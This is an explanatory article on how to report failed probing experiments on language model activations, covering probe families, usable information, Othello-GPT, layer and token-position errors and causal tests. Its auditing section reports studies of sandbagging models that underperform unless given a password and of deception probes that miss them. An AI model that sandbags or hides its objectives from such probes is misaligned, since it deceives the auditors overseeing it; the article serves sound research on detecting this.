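# How to Report Null and Negative Probing Results

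## What a failed probe is, and how it becomes a claim about a model

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict a property such as the tense of a sentence, the last digit of a sum, or whether a statement is true. The network stays frozen while the probe trains. If the probe predicts the property well on examples outside its training data, the activations carry information about that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies of word vectors from 2015, and it has since become a standard tool for examining language models.

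Probes often fail. Because of the details of the probing procedure, a low score supports a much weaker claim than the common conclusion that the network "does not represent" the property.

### How a probing experiment works

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (often several thousand of them). The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, or layers, each of which adds something to every vector, drawing on the other tokens in the text. The numbers at any stage are called activations, and the running vector that passes from block to block is called the residual stream. A text of 50 tokens in a model of 28 layers yields 1,400 vectors, and a simple probe reads only one of them per text. A description of a probe therefore has to give its layer (the block after which it reads) and its position (the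 token whose vector it reads).

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, give a compact example of the whole procedure. They studied small models that act as office agents and ask needless questions. Each text shows the model a one-line task, such as shipping the draft for Sam, and a workspace of three items. The texts come in pairs that word the task identically, but the workspace makes the request clear in one and leaves it ambiguous in the other, so one text is labeled "clear" and the other "ambiguous". The researchers ran the texts through the model and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, at every layer. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict the label on part of the pairs and tested it on held-out pairs.

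In Belinkov's notation, *f*ₗ(*x*) is the activation that a model *f* produces at layer *l* for an input *x*, and *g* is the probe, so the probe's guess is *g*(*f*ₗ(*x*)). The probe's score depends on *g* and on the labelled texts as much as on *f*. This causes most of the trouble with failed probes, because the researcher wants to learn about *f* alone.

The probe family is the set of functions from which *g* is chosen. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a learned weight and adds up the results, *w* · *h* + *b*; if the sum passes a cutoff, the output is yes. Logistic regression, the usual choice, also converts the sum into a probability. A one-hidden-layer network (one kind of multilayer perceptron, or MLP) adds a layer of simple units between the activation and the output, so it can combine features before classifying. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*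 (2026), a study of arithmetic in small models, uses both a linear probe and a network of 64 such units on activations at the equals sign. A kernel probe compares a new activation with the training activations and gives the most similar ones the most weight. In the common radial version, the similarity is exp(−γ‖*h* − *h*ᵢ‖²), which falls with distance, so the boundary between yes and no can bend around clusters.

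For a property with two values, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

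The choice of probe can change this number substantially. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sorted a reasoning model's wrong answers by how they failed. Some were ruined attempts, in which a single step spoiled an answer that could still have succeeded. Others were near misses, which were still recoverable at every point the researchers checked. One probe scored a random ruined attempt above a random near miss with probability 0.76. A second probe, with a different training design but access to the same layers, did so with probability 0.40, so it tended to rank the two kinds of failure in the opposite order.

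### From the null result to the negative claim

A probing result is null when the probe does not beat its stated comparison score, which varies with the task. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained probes to sort Wikipedia sentences into eight classes by length, using only a vector for each sentence. Always guessing the most common class is right 20.1% of the time, so a score near 20% would have been a null result. On their two-way tasks, such as telling which of two words came first, the comparison score was 50%.

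A negative claim is a statement about the model that someone infers from a null result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines a property as linearly represented at a given layer of a given model, over a given distribution of texts, if there exist weights *W* and an offset *b* for which the expected loss is at most some tolerance ε. Denying this means claiming that *every* choice of *W* and *b* has an expected loss above ε. An experiment evaluates one choice, which training found on a finite sample, by estimating its loss on another finite sample. With a linear probe and ample data, the gap between this result and the denial is small, because training reliably finds weights close to the best. But "the model does not represent X" also covers every other layer, position and probe family, which the experiment did not test.

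Researchers have been making this leap for about as long as they have been probing, and a footnote in Belinkov's survey gives two early examples. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) wrote in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues wrote that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a sentence's vector, the property is "not encoded in the representation", and added in brackets, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way", given how the vector is likely to be used.

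The bracket changes the claim a good deal. Adi and colleagues were studying general-purpose sentence vectors, which other people would feed into their own classifiers. A property that a classifier cannot extract is effectively missing for those users. The argument does not carry over to activations inside a language model, because they are used by the rest of the network, which can do things that a small probe cannot.

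Hupkes and colleagues were more careful in practice than their maxim suggests. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence word by word, to evaluate nested sums, and wanted to know whether it solved each bracket separately and stored the results or kept a running total. They chose a linear probe so that it would read values out rather than compute them. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the values that the bracket-by-bracket method requires. They concluded that a fully recursive strategy "appears unlikely". That inference is reasonable, and the same procedure's success on the running total supports it, but the network could still have stored bracket results in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

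Some recent papers report a null result without turning it into a claim about the model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports thousands of linear probes on a model doing arithmetic. For the digits of the result, it reports finding no "evidence that a single linear probe reliably recovers" the digit at the last token of the prompt or two-thirds of the way through the model's reasoning. This wording limits the finding to one probe family and two positions.

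### Why probes fail

When a preregistered probe failed in *Before the Choice* (2026), the result could mean either that the activations did not make the information accessible or that the instrument could not read information that was there. The usual causes of a null result are more specific. The property may be absent, present in a form the probe cannot read, or present in a place that was not probed. There may also be too little data, faulty labels, or broken code.

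It is hard to show directly that a concept is absent from a model's representations, because the only sign of absence is that every probe fails. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on three models and found that both stayed near chance on some concepts, including syntactic ones. It concludes that a more expressive probe would not detect those concepts either, but the result does not establish this. The failure of two probe families makes absence more likely, but both used the same labels and texts, and a fault in either would make both fail.

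The best-known case of information held in a form a probe can't read comes from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white. When the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% with the network unchanged.

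A little arithmetic explains how this can happen. Let *a* be +1 if a stone belongs to the player to move and −1 if not, and let *b* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The stone is black exactly when *a* and *b* have the same sign. Suppose the activation holds *a* and *b* as two separate numbers and all four combinations are equally common. Then every linear probe for colour has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because any weighting that raises one of the two "black" combinations lowers the other by the same amount. A network with two hidden units can compute |*a* + *b*|, which is 2 for black and 0 for white, and gets every stone right. The colour was never missing. (What it means for a network to preserve information that a given probe cannot read is a question about kinds of absence.)

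Probing the wrong layer can also produce a null. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) altered a year in each of a set of biographies and had a language model break the biographies into single claims. Yen then tested whether a probe trained on other data could distinguish claims in which the model had restored the true year from claims in which it had copied the false one. The probe's AUC was 0.98 at layer 28 but 0.53 at layer 22, so a study that tested this probe only at layer 22 would have reported a null. Probes trained on the claims themselves scored at least 0.98 at every layer tested, so the distinction was also decodable at layer 22 by a probe with different weights. The first probe's 0.98 should be interpreted cautiously, because random directions at layer 28 scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91 on the same small set of claims.

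Mistakes in the position a probe reads are harder to notice. Subhnil and colleagues found that no single probe located the step that ruined an attempt better than a rule based only on the attempt's length. They also disclose that, for about half of the attempts, the position their probes read for the final step lies in an earlier step. They limit the finding to the probe designs, labels, layers and data they tested, and the misplaced positions are a concrete reason to do so.

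A linear probe can miss a real signal when data is scarce, because it may have thousands of weights to fit and only a few hundred examples to fit them on. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) derives a detectability threshold that determines when a null result is meaningful.

Faulty labels make a perfect probe look mediocre. Suppose half of the examples marked "deceptive" are no different from the honest ones. A probe that detects true deception without error will rank the genuine half above every honest example and do no better than chance on the rest, for an AUC of 0.75. If nine in ten are mislabelled, the AUC drops to 0.55, which many readers would call a null. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. Many existing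 examples come from models in fictional scenarios, where it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is just playing a role.

Broken code can also produce a result that looks exactly like absence. Different model families store their layers under different names in software, and *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes a mismatch of this kind that would have silently returned zeros in place of one model's activations. If every activation is zero, every example gets the same score, all pairs tie, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. Zavattari and colleagues report that their checks and audits caught five bugs in their own software, two of which would have produced a false conclusion. Yen reports that duplicated start-of-text tokens were a pitfall in the study's own probing pipeline and can change the conclusions. In the same project, a careless split put the two versions of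 an example on opposite sides of the train-test boundary, and accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244, well below chance. With the pairs kept together, it was 0.56. An error that pushes a score that far below chance is easier to notice than one that leaves it near chance, where it looks like an ordinary null.

### What an auditor stands to lose

In many studies, a mistaken negative claim does little harm beyond adding a wrong sentence to the literature, but it does more when someone acts on it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives. Suppose an auditor wants to certify that a model lacks a trait of this kind, runs a probe for it, and gets an AUC of 0.52. If the trait is absent, the certificate is correct. If the result has any of the other causes, the auditor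 may clear a model that has the trait, and the developer may release it with fewer safeguards than it needs. The right next step also depends on the cause, and could be trying another probe family or layer, collecting more examples, improving the labels, or checking the code for bugs.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which "sandbagged", meaning that they performed below their real ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find the sandbaggers, and its tools included linear probes for deception. On one sandbagger, called Cedar, the probe scores were clearly raised across many tests. On another, called Oak, analysis after the game showed that the probes indicated no more deception when the model was sandbagging than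 when the password had unlocked it. Success on Cedar therefore did not guarantee success on Oak, even though both came from the same base model.

The auditors avoided being misled because they had tested the probes first. They instructed Oak to underperform, saw that the deception scores did not rise as the underperformance grew, and set those probes aside. This test requires a model that will display the trait on request. When the trait is strategic deception, the objection of Smith and colleagues also applies. A model that deceives because the auditor told it to may only be following instructions, and a probe that responds to this could still miss strategic deception.

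## Deciding which kind of absence is claimed

When a probe for some property X fails, the claim that the model "does not represent X" can mean three things. It can mean that the information is gone, because texts that differ in X produce the same activation; that a stated probe family cannot decode X; or that the model does not use X to produce its output. If the information is gone, no probe can decode it and the model cannot use it. But a model may contain information that a probe cannot decode, and it may not use information that a probe decodes easily, so each claim needs its own evidence.

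### Whether the information is gone

For most properties that researchers probe for, the information is provably still in the activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, the function from a prompt to the model's final activation at the last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different activations. In symbols, if *s* ≠ *s*′, then *r*(*s*; θ) ≠ *r*(*s*′; θ), where *s* and *s*′ are prompts, *r* is the activation and θ is the trained model's weights.

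The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual language model design, which process each token using only that token and earlier ones. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and real-analytic components. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU and tanh satisfy. The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian. Training must use finitely many gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

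In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore give both prompts the same activation (a collision) with probability zero. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any, so training does not create collisions either. There are finitely many possible prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

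They also looked for collisions in real models, counting two activations as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart. They compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. The prompts tested are still a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the general claim depends on the proof.

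Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". If an activation determines the prompt, it also determines everything the prompt determines, such as the tense of its main verb.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) had reached the same conclusion about BERT, an earlier language model, by assuming that no two of its activations coincide. Its experiments include a clear case of false absence. For parts of speech in Turkish, a probe on BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word, while a probe on fixed word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence, left only 0.23. Taken at face value, these results mean that BERT's activations held less information about part of speech than the word alone, which is impossible if each activation determines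 its word. The apparent deficit came from the difficulty of training probes on finite data.

The theorem has several limits that matter for probing:

- **It covers only properties that the prompt fixes.** Two people can type the same prompt, one sincerely and one not, and the activations will be identical. Whether a randomly sampled answer will turn out correct also depends on draws that the model has yet to make.
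- **An activation reflects only the text up to its own token.** If token 40 settles a property, a probe at token 10 can at best guess it from the opening. Here the information really is absent.
- **The theorem also holds for an untrained network.** Random weights preserve the tense of every sentence, so the presence of the information shows nothing about what the model has learned.
- **Real models round their numbers.** *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) lists finite precision among the theorem's caveats. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no exact collisions, but a measure of how well activations keep prompts apart could shrink substantially with longer texts and when weights were stored in very few bits. Nikolaou and colleagues, who measured plain distance, found that storing weights in fewer bits increased it.

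The theorem also doesn't show how hard the information is to read. It guarantees that some function maps the activation back to the prompt, but that function could be as unwieldy as a lookup table of every possible prompt. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to reconstruct ten-token prompts from the activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their method recovers one token at a time, adjusting a candidate until the model reproduces the recorded activation. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly at a moderate setting and 97.5% with a longer and wider search, which took 27.5 seconds per token. A faster algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every prompt in their tests. Both methods need the model's weights and the activations at every token, whereas a typical probe gets one vector and a few hundred or thousand labelled examples.

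### Whether a stated probe family can read it

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition of information that takes account of the reader's abilities. Their motivating example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In classical information theory, the messages contain the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal them. To a reader who cannot break the code, they contain almost nothing useful. The definition is

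*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

In a probing study, *X* is the activation, *Y* is the property, and *V* is the probe family. Each probe in *V* outputs a probability for every possible value of *Y*, and its loss on an example, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) is the lowest average loss the family can reach when the probe receives no activation and must give the same probabilities for every example. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average loss it can reach, or approach, with the activation. The difference, *I*ᵥ, is the usable information, which is the number of bits by which the activation improves the family's best predictions. If *V* contains every possible function, *I*ᵥ equals mutual information.

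The simplified Othello example shows how much the family matters. In it, the activation holds two numbers, *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1. A stone is black if their signs match and white if they differ, a relation called exclusive-or.

The four combinations are equally common, so without the activation the best prediction is a probability of ½, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) is 1 bit. With logistic regression as the probe family, the weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) and (−*w*₁, −*w*₂) give the same average loss, because reversing the signs of both *a* and *b* never changes the stone's colour. The loss is convex, so the point halfway between them, where both weights are zero, is at least as good. The best logistic probe therefore outputs ½ for every activation. Its loss is 1 bit, the usable information is 0, and the AUC is 0.5.

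The network with two hidden units gets every stone right, so its AUC is 1, its loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, and the usable information is 1 bit.

In this example, it would be correct to report that colour is not linearly decodable here, but false to report that the activation has no information about colour. If a later layer multiplied *a* by *b* and stored the product, a linear probe there would score 1. That layer would hold no new information in the classical sense, but as Xu and colleagues point out, computation can create usable information. The result also depends on the choice of score. A linear rule with a well-placed cutoff classifies three of the four combinations correctly, an accuracy of 75%, even though every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5.

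A successful probe gives a lower bound on the usable information, but a failed probe gives no upper bound unless training came close to the best probe in the family, which is less certain for neural networks than for linear probes. Xu and colleagues also prove that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size and can be larger for more complex families.

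### Simple or powerful probes

Researchers disagree about which probe family sets the right standard. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue for limiting the probe's power. If an activation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so the probe's success may reflect the probe more than the model. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict parts of speech and, as a control task, to predict labels they had assigned to words at random. A linear probe and a one-hidden-layer network did about equally well on parts of speech, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so the network was much better at memorising each word's label.

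Pimentel and colleagues argue, by contrast, that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. In their framework, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that reads the answer from the activation. They accept that simple probes may show how easy the information is to extract, but argue that the field still needs a rigorous definition of "easy".

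Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose to measure that effort by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits a first batch in full, both sides train the same probe on it, and the probe's predictions then help to compress the next, larger batch. The total number of bits, called the description length, is small if the probe learns the rule from few examples. On one ELMo layer, the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers was only modestly higher on parts of speech (97.5%) than on arbitrary labels (91.9%), but the description lengths were 96 kilobits for parts of speech and 515 for arbitrary labels.

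These views lead to different readings of a null result. For Hewitt and Liang, a null result from a linear probe means that the property is not in a format that a simple readout can use. For Pimentel and colleagues, it is a loose estimate and a reason to try a stronger probe. On Voita and Titov's measure, absence is a matter of degree. A null result means that the activations did not shorten the message at this sample size, and more examples might reveal a pattern.

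The main objection to powerful probes is that their successes can be misleading, so it matters much less when the probe fails. If a network that could have memorised the task still does not beat the comparison score on new examples, the negative result is stronger than one from a linear probe, provided the network had enough training data. It makes sense to report results from both probes, because if the linear probe fails and the network succeeds, this suggests that the linear probe failed because of the format of the information.

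### Whether the model uses it

A model can carry information that plays no part in its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. For the same kind of network trained on ordinary data, probe accuracy was 82.9%. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above guessing.

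Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for a link between decodability and behaviour in 32 newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, then tested whether the probes' scores predicted how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical near-copy. None of the three kinds had scores that predicted this to a statistically significant degree over the full set of English tests.

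This is itself a null result from 32 data points. For the best-known of the probes, the published fit implies a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Comparisons within models support the conclusion more strongly. On three of four difficult test sets, most models showed only 40–60% agreement between whether the probe found the crucial grammatical link and whether the model chose the right sentence. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter the activations, so their study shows that decodability is a poor guide to behaviour, but not what the models use.

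Testing whether a model uses decodable information requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after breaking a truth probe down into smaller features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found three decodable quantities, including nesting depth, in a small transformer that processes brackets, but the model used only the identity of the innermost open bracket.

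Many studies use a simpler intervention, which removes only the direction that a linear probe found. If *ŵ* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used this kind of intervention on a model that solves puzzles such as Sudoku. Many task variables were decodable, but removing their directions had weak effects, comparable to those of random controls. These weak effects do not establish that the model does not need the variables.

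*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this does not follow. Suppose the activation stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the altered activations reads the second copy perfectly. If the model relies on the second copy, its behaviour does not change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not need *y*. If the model relies on the first copy, performance collapses even though *y* is still available.

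Jiang found the same pattern in trained networks. In a small transformer that tracks nesting depth, removing the probe's direction lowered task accuracy by close to a third, yet a newly trained probe still scored 1.000. Jiang then removed one direction after another, retraining the probe each time, until the probe fell to chance or 100 directions had been removed. On two other tasks, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. Most of the task performance therefore depended on variables that had looked irrelevant. In many of these runs the probe still scored above chance after 100 removals, so the removal was incomplete.

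A model can also work when a linear probe cannot read the relevant information. In the exclusive-or example, the next layer could compute the stone's colour even though no linear probe could. Jiang reports one training run in which removing 23 directions lowered a new linear probe's score to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, yet the model solved its task as well as before. A single run is weak evidence, but it shows why a null result from a linear probe cannot establish that a model does not use a property. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one, since a model cannot use what it does not encode. That argument holds only if the probe could have read every form of the information that the model can use.

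### The sentence each result permits

If the prompt determines a property, a failed probe never justifies writing "the information is gone" about the last token. The results below justify narrower claims. Below, "layer 20" stands for whichever layer a study tested.

| Result | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| The probe read a token that comes before the text that settles X. | "The activation at this token cannot reflect the later text that settles X." |
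| Linear probes failed at layer 20, at the last prompt token. | "On these texts, our linear probes did not predict X above the comparison score from layer 20 at the last prompt token." |
| Linear probes failed there, but a small network succeeded. | "X is decodable there by a one-hidden-layer network, but our linear probes did not recover it." |
| Researchers removed directions until a newly trained linear probe fell to chance, and task performance did not change. | "The model did not need linearly decodable information about X at layer 20 to perform this task." |

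## Recording the search: probes, layers, positions and labels

Suppose a paper reports that linear probes reading layer 20 at the last prompt token did not predict X better than the comparison score. To judge how broadly this null result applies, a reader needs to know whether the researchers also tried layer 10, which other tokens they read, how much data the probes had, and how they decided which texts were examples of X.

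Changing only the labels reversed the null result for Othello-GPT, so labels belong in such a record. They are easy to leave out because they look like part of the question.

### A null reversed by new labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs trapped in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the sequence of squares played, without the board state or disc colours. On held-out games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

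Li and colleagues tested whether the activations held the state of the board. They labelled every square black, white or empty after each move and trained probes on the activation at the latest move. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, not far below 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that any internal representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form".

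Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but changed the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so an unflipped black disc changed labels with every move. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty correctly classified 99.6% of squares at the best layer, while linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0%. This fits the exclusive-or example, in which a linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from its ownership and whose turn it is.

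The two sets of labels describe the same board, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. So the conclusion that the board has no simple linear form was wrong, although the error rates behind it were correct for the labels Li and colleagues used. A claim limited to "linear probes for black, white and empty" would still hold.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses the directions their probes found. They picked a disc, added the "mine" or "yours" direction for its square to the activations, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without this change. Some attention heads, the components that draw information from other tokens, attended only to every second move, which is further evidence that the model tracks players rather than colours.

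Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the high accuracy in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained linear probes on 50,000 games and reached 99.4% at the end of layer 5. They then removed the directions the probes used and trained new probes, which scored 33%. They concluded that the model holds no second copy of the board, though the test covers only linear copies at one layer. The 33% also needs a stated comparison score. It matches random guessing among three labels, but in Li and colleagues' data, always answering "empty" would be right 53% of the time.

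The linear colour probes' accuracy of about 75% is only slightly better than a probe could achieve by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of each disc. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested the linear colour probe on 1,000 new games, and it scored 74.5%. About 46% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed disc colours at random would score 46% + 54%/2 = 73%.

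Garg also trained a classifier on a summary of the moves, without any activations. The summary recorded whether anyone had played on the square, which player, and how many moves ago, but left out later flips. This classifier reached 80%. A score reachable without the model's learned activations is a floor, and the linear colour probe fell below this one. By that standard the original linear result was a null, because the probe recovered nothing beyond disc placement. The same probe would have looked like a success against a classifier given only the square and the move number, which reached 62%.

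The same activations did contain information about flips. A nonlinear colour probe scored 89.2% and closed 45% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The linear probe for the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" scored 98.6% and closed 92% of its gap.

### Recording the labels and the model

A record of the labels should give the rule that assigns them, the share of examples in each class, any examples left out, and every alternative set of labels the researchers tried. The same texts can give a null under one set of labels and a perfect score under another. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* tested probes on sentences that mention no demographic group. Probes detected nothing in any of 72 tests when the labels were random, as expected. But when the labels marked whether men or women dominate the occupation in the sentence, linear probes had an AUC of 1.000 in all six models.

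These probes may simply have recognised the job titles, because there were only 16 occupations, each in several sentences. Probes trained to separate words such as "man" and "woman" in other sentences provide better evidence. Without any training on the neutral sentences, they predicted the stereotype with AUCs between 0.688 and 0.873. Someone who saw only the 72 null results could easily have concluded that the neutral sentences carry no information about gender.

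A model's name is often not enough to identify it. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT, with the same architecture, on games from human championships. The lowest error rate for a nonlinear probe was 9.4% on that network and 1.7% on the first. For a language model, the record should give the exact release, whether it is the base or chat version, any prompt template, and, if the model generated the probed text, the sampling settings.

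Some of these details are hard to recover later. In their study of how reasoning models fail, Subhnil and colleagues sampled many continuations of each attempt to produce their labels. They did not keep the script and cannot recover its random seed from the stored outputs. They also have no record of which attempts trained one of their comparison probes, so some of the attempts used to test it may have been in its training data.

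### Which tokens the probe read

The misplaced readings in the study by Subhnil and colleagues came from a mismatch in how the software counted tokens. The researchers split each attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens and meant to read one activation near the end of each step.

Their software put filler tokens in front of shorter attempts so that it could process attempts of different lengths together, but the stored positions did not account for the filler. With 300 filler tokens in front, a reading meant for token 5,000 was taken at token 4,700. The shift was as large as 512 tokens. As a result, the reading for the final step fell inside that step in only 51.0% of the smaller model's attempts and 51.6% of the larger model's.

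On 2,289 held-out attempts by the smaller model, a probe trained to locate the step that ruined the attempt came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time. The rule based only on length reached 46.9%, and the probe did not beat it in any of ten runs. The average of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), but only under one of two training settings. On the larger model, the researchers tested only one kind of probe, which also did worse than the rule.

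A reading taken 300 tokens early misses whatever the model wrote in those tokens, so a mistake made there first shows up in the reading for a later step. Since the score allows an error of two steps, this may have lowered it only a little. Subhnil and colleagues think noisy labels mattered more. They had identified each ruinous step from only 4 to 16 continuations at every second step, and two rounds of labelling gave different failure types for 84 of 815 attempts.

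They did not score the probes again with corrected positions, so the size of the effect is unknown, and their claim does not rule out that the activations carry the location of the step. Researchers can catch this kind of error early by printing the token at each recorded position in a few dozen texts and comparing it with the intended one.

Some studies pool the tokens instead of choosing one, usually by averaging their activations. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* does this for every sentence. Averaging removes the risk of choosing the wrong token, but it can weaken a signal carried by only one token. Suppose the property shifts the activation at just one of 50 tokens, by *d*, and every token has independent noise of size σ. The average shifts by *d*/50, while its noise falls only to σ/√50, so the signal-to-noise ratio is lower by a factor of √50, or about a seventh of its value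 at the right token. In a real model, later tokens often carry some of the signal too, so the loss is usually smaller. Even so, a null result from averaged activations doesn't rule out that a probe on a single token would have worked.

### Which layers, and who chose the best one

The last layer can be a poor choice for a probe, though it is often the most convenient to read. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* scanned every layer of two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, for four demographic properties: gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a demographic term, the AUC was close to 1 at every layer, so the scan was uninformative. When only 30% of the sentences contained one, the last layer was not the best in any of the eight combinations of model and property, and the best layer beat it by 0.009 to 0.060 AUC.

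The best layer varied, and in five of the eight combinations it was layer 1 or 2. The paper's explanation is that the signal came from particular words, and information about words is strongest in early layers. A more abstract property could easily peak elsewhere, so this result is a reason to scan all layers rather than favor the early ones.

The best layer also depends on the probe. In Li and colleagues' Othello study, the linear colour probes had their lowest error rate after layer 3 and the nonlinear ones after layer 7. If the researchers had tested the nonlinear probe only at the linear probe's best layer, they would have reported an error rate of 4.8% instead of 1.7%. A search that tries a second probe only at the first probe's best layer can therefore miss the layer where the second probe performs best.

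In a scan, the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a property is absent and a researcher tests 32 layers on the same 100 examples, 50 from each class. Each AUC would vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the 32 scores were independent, the highest would average about 0.62, and there would be an 81% chance that at least one layer passed a significance test at the 5% level. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

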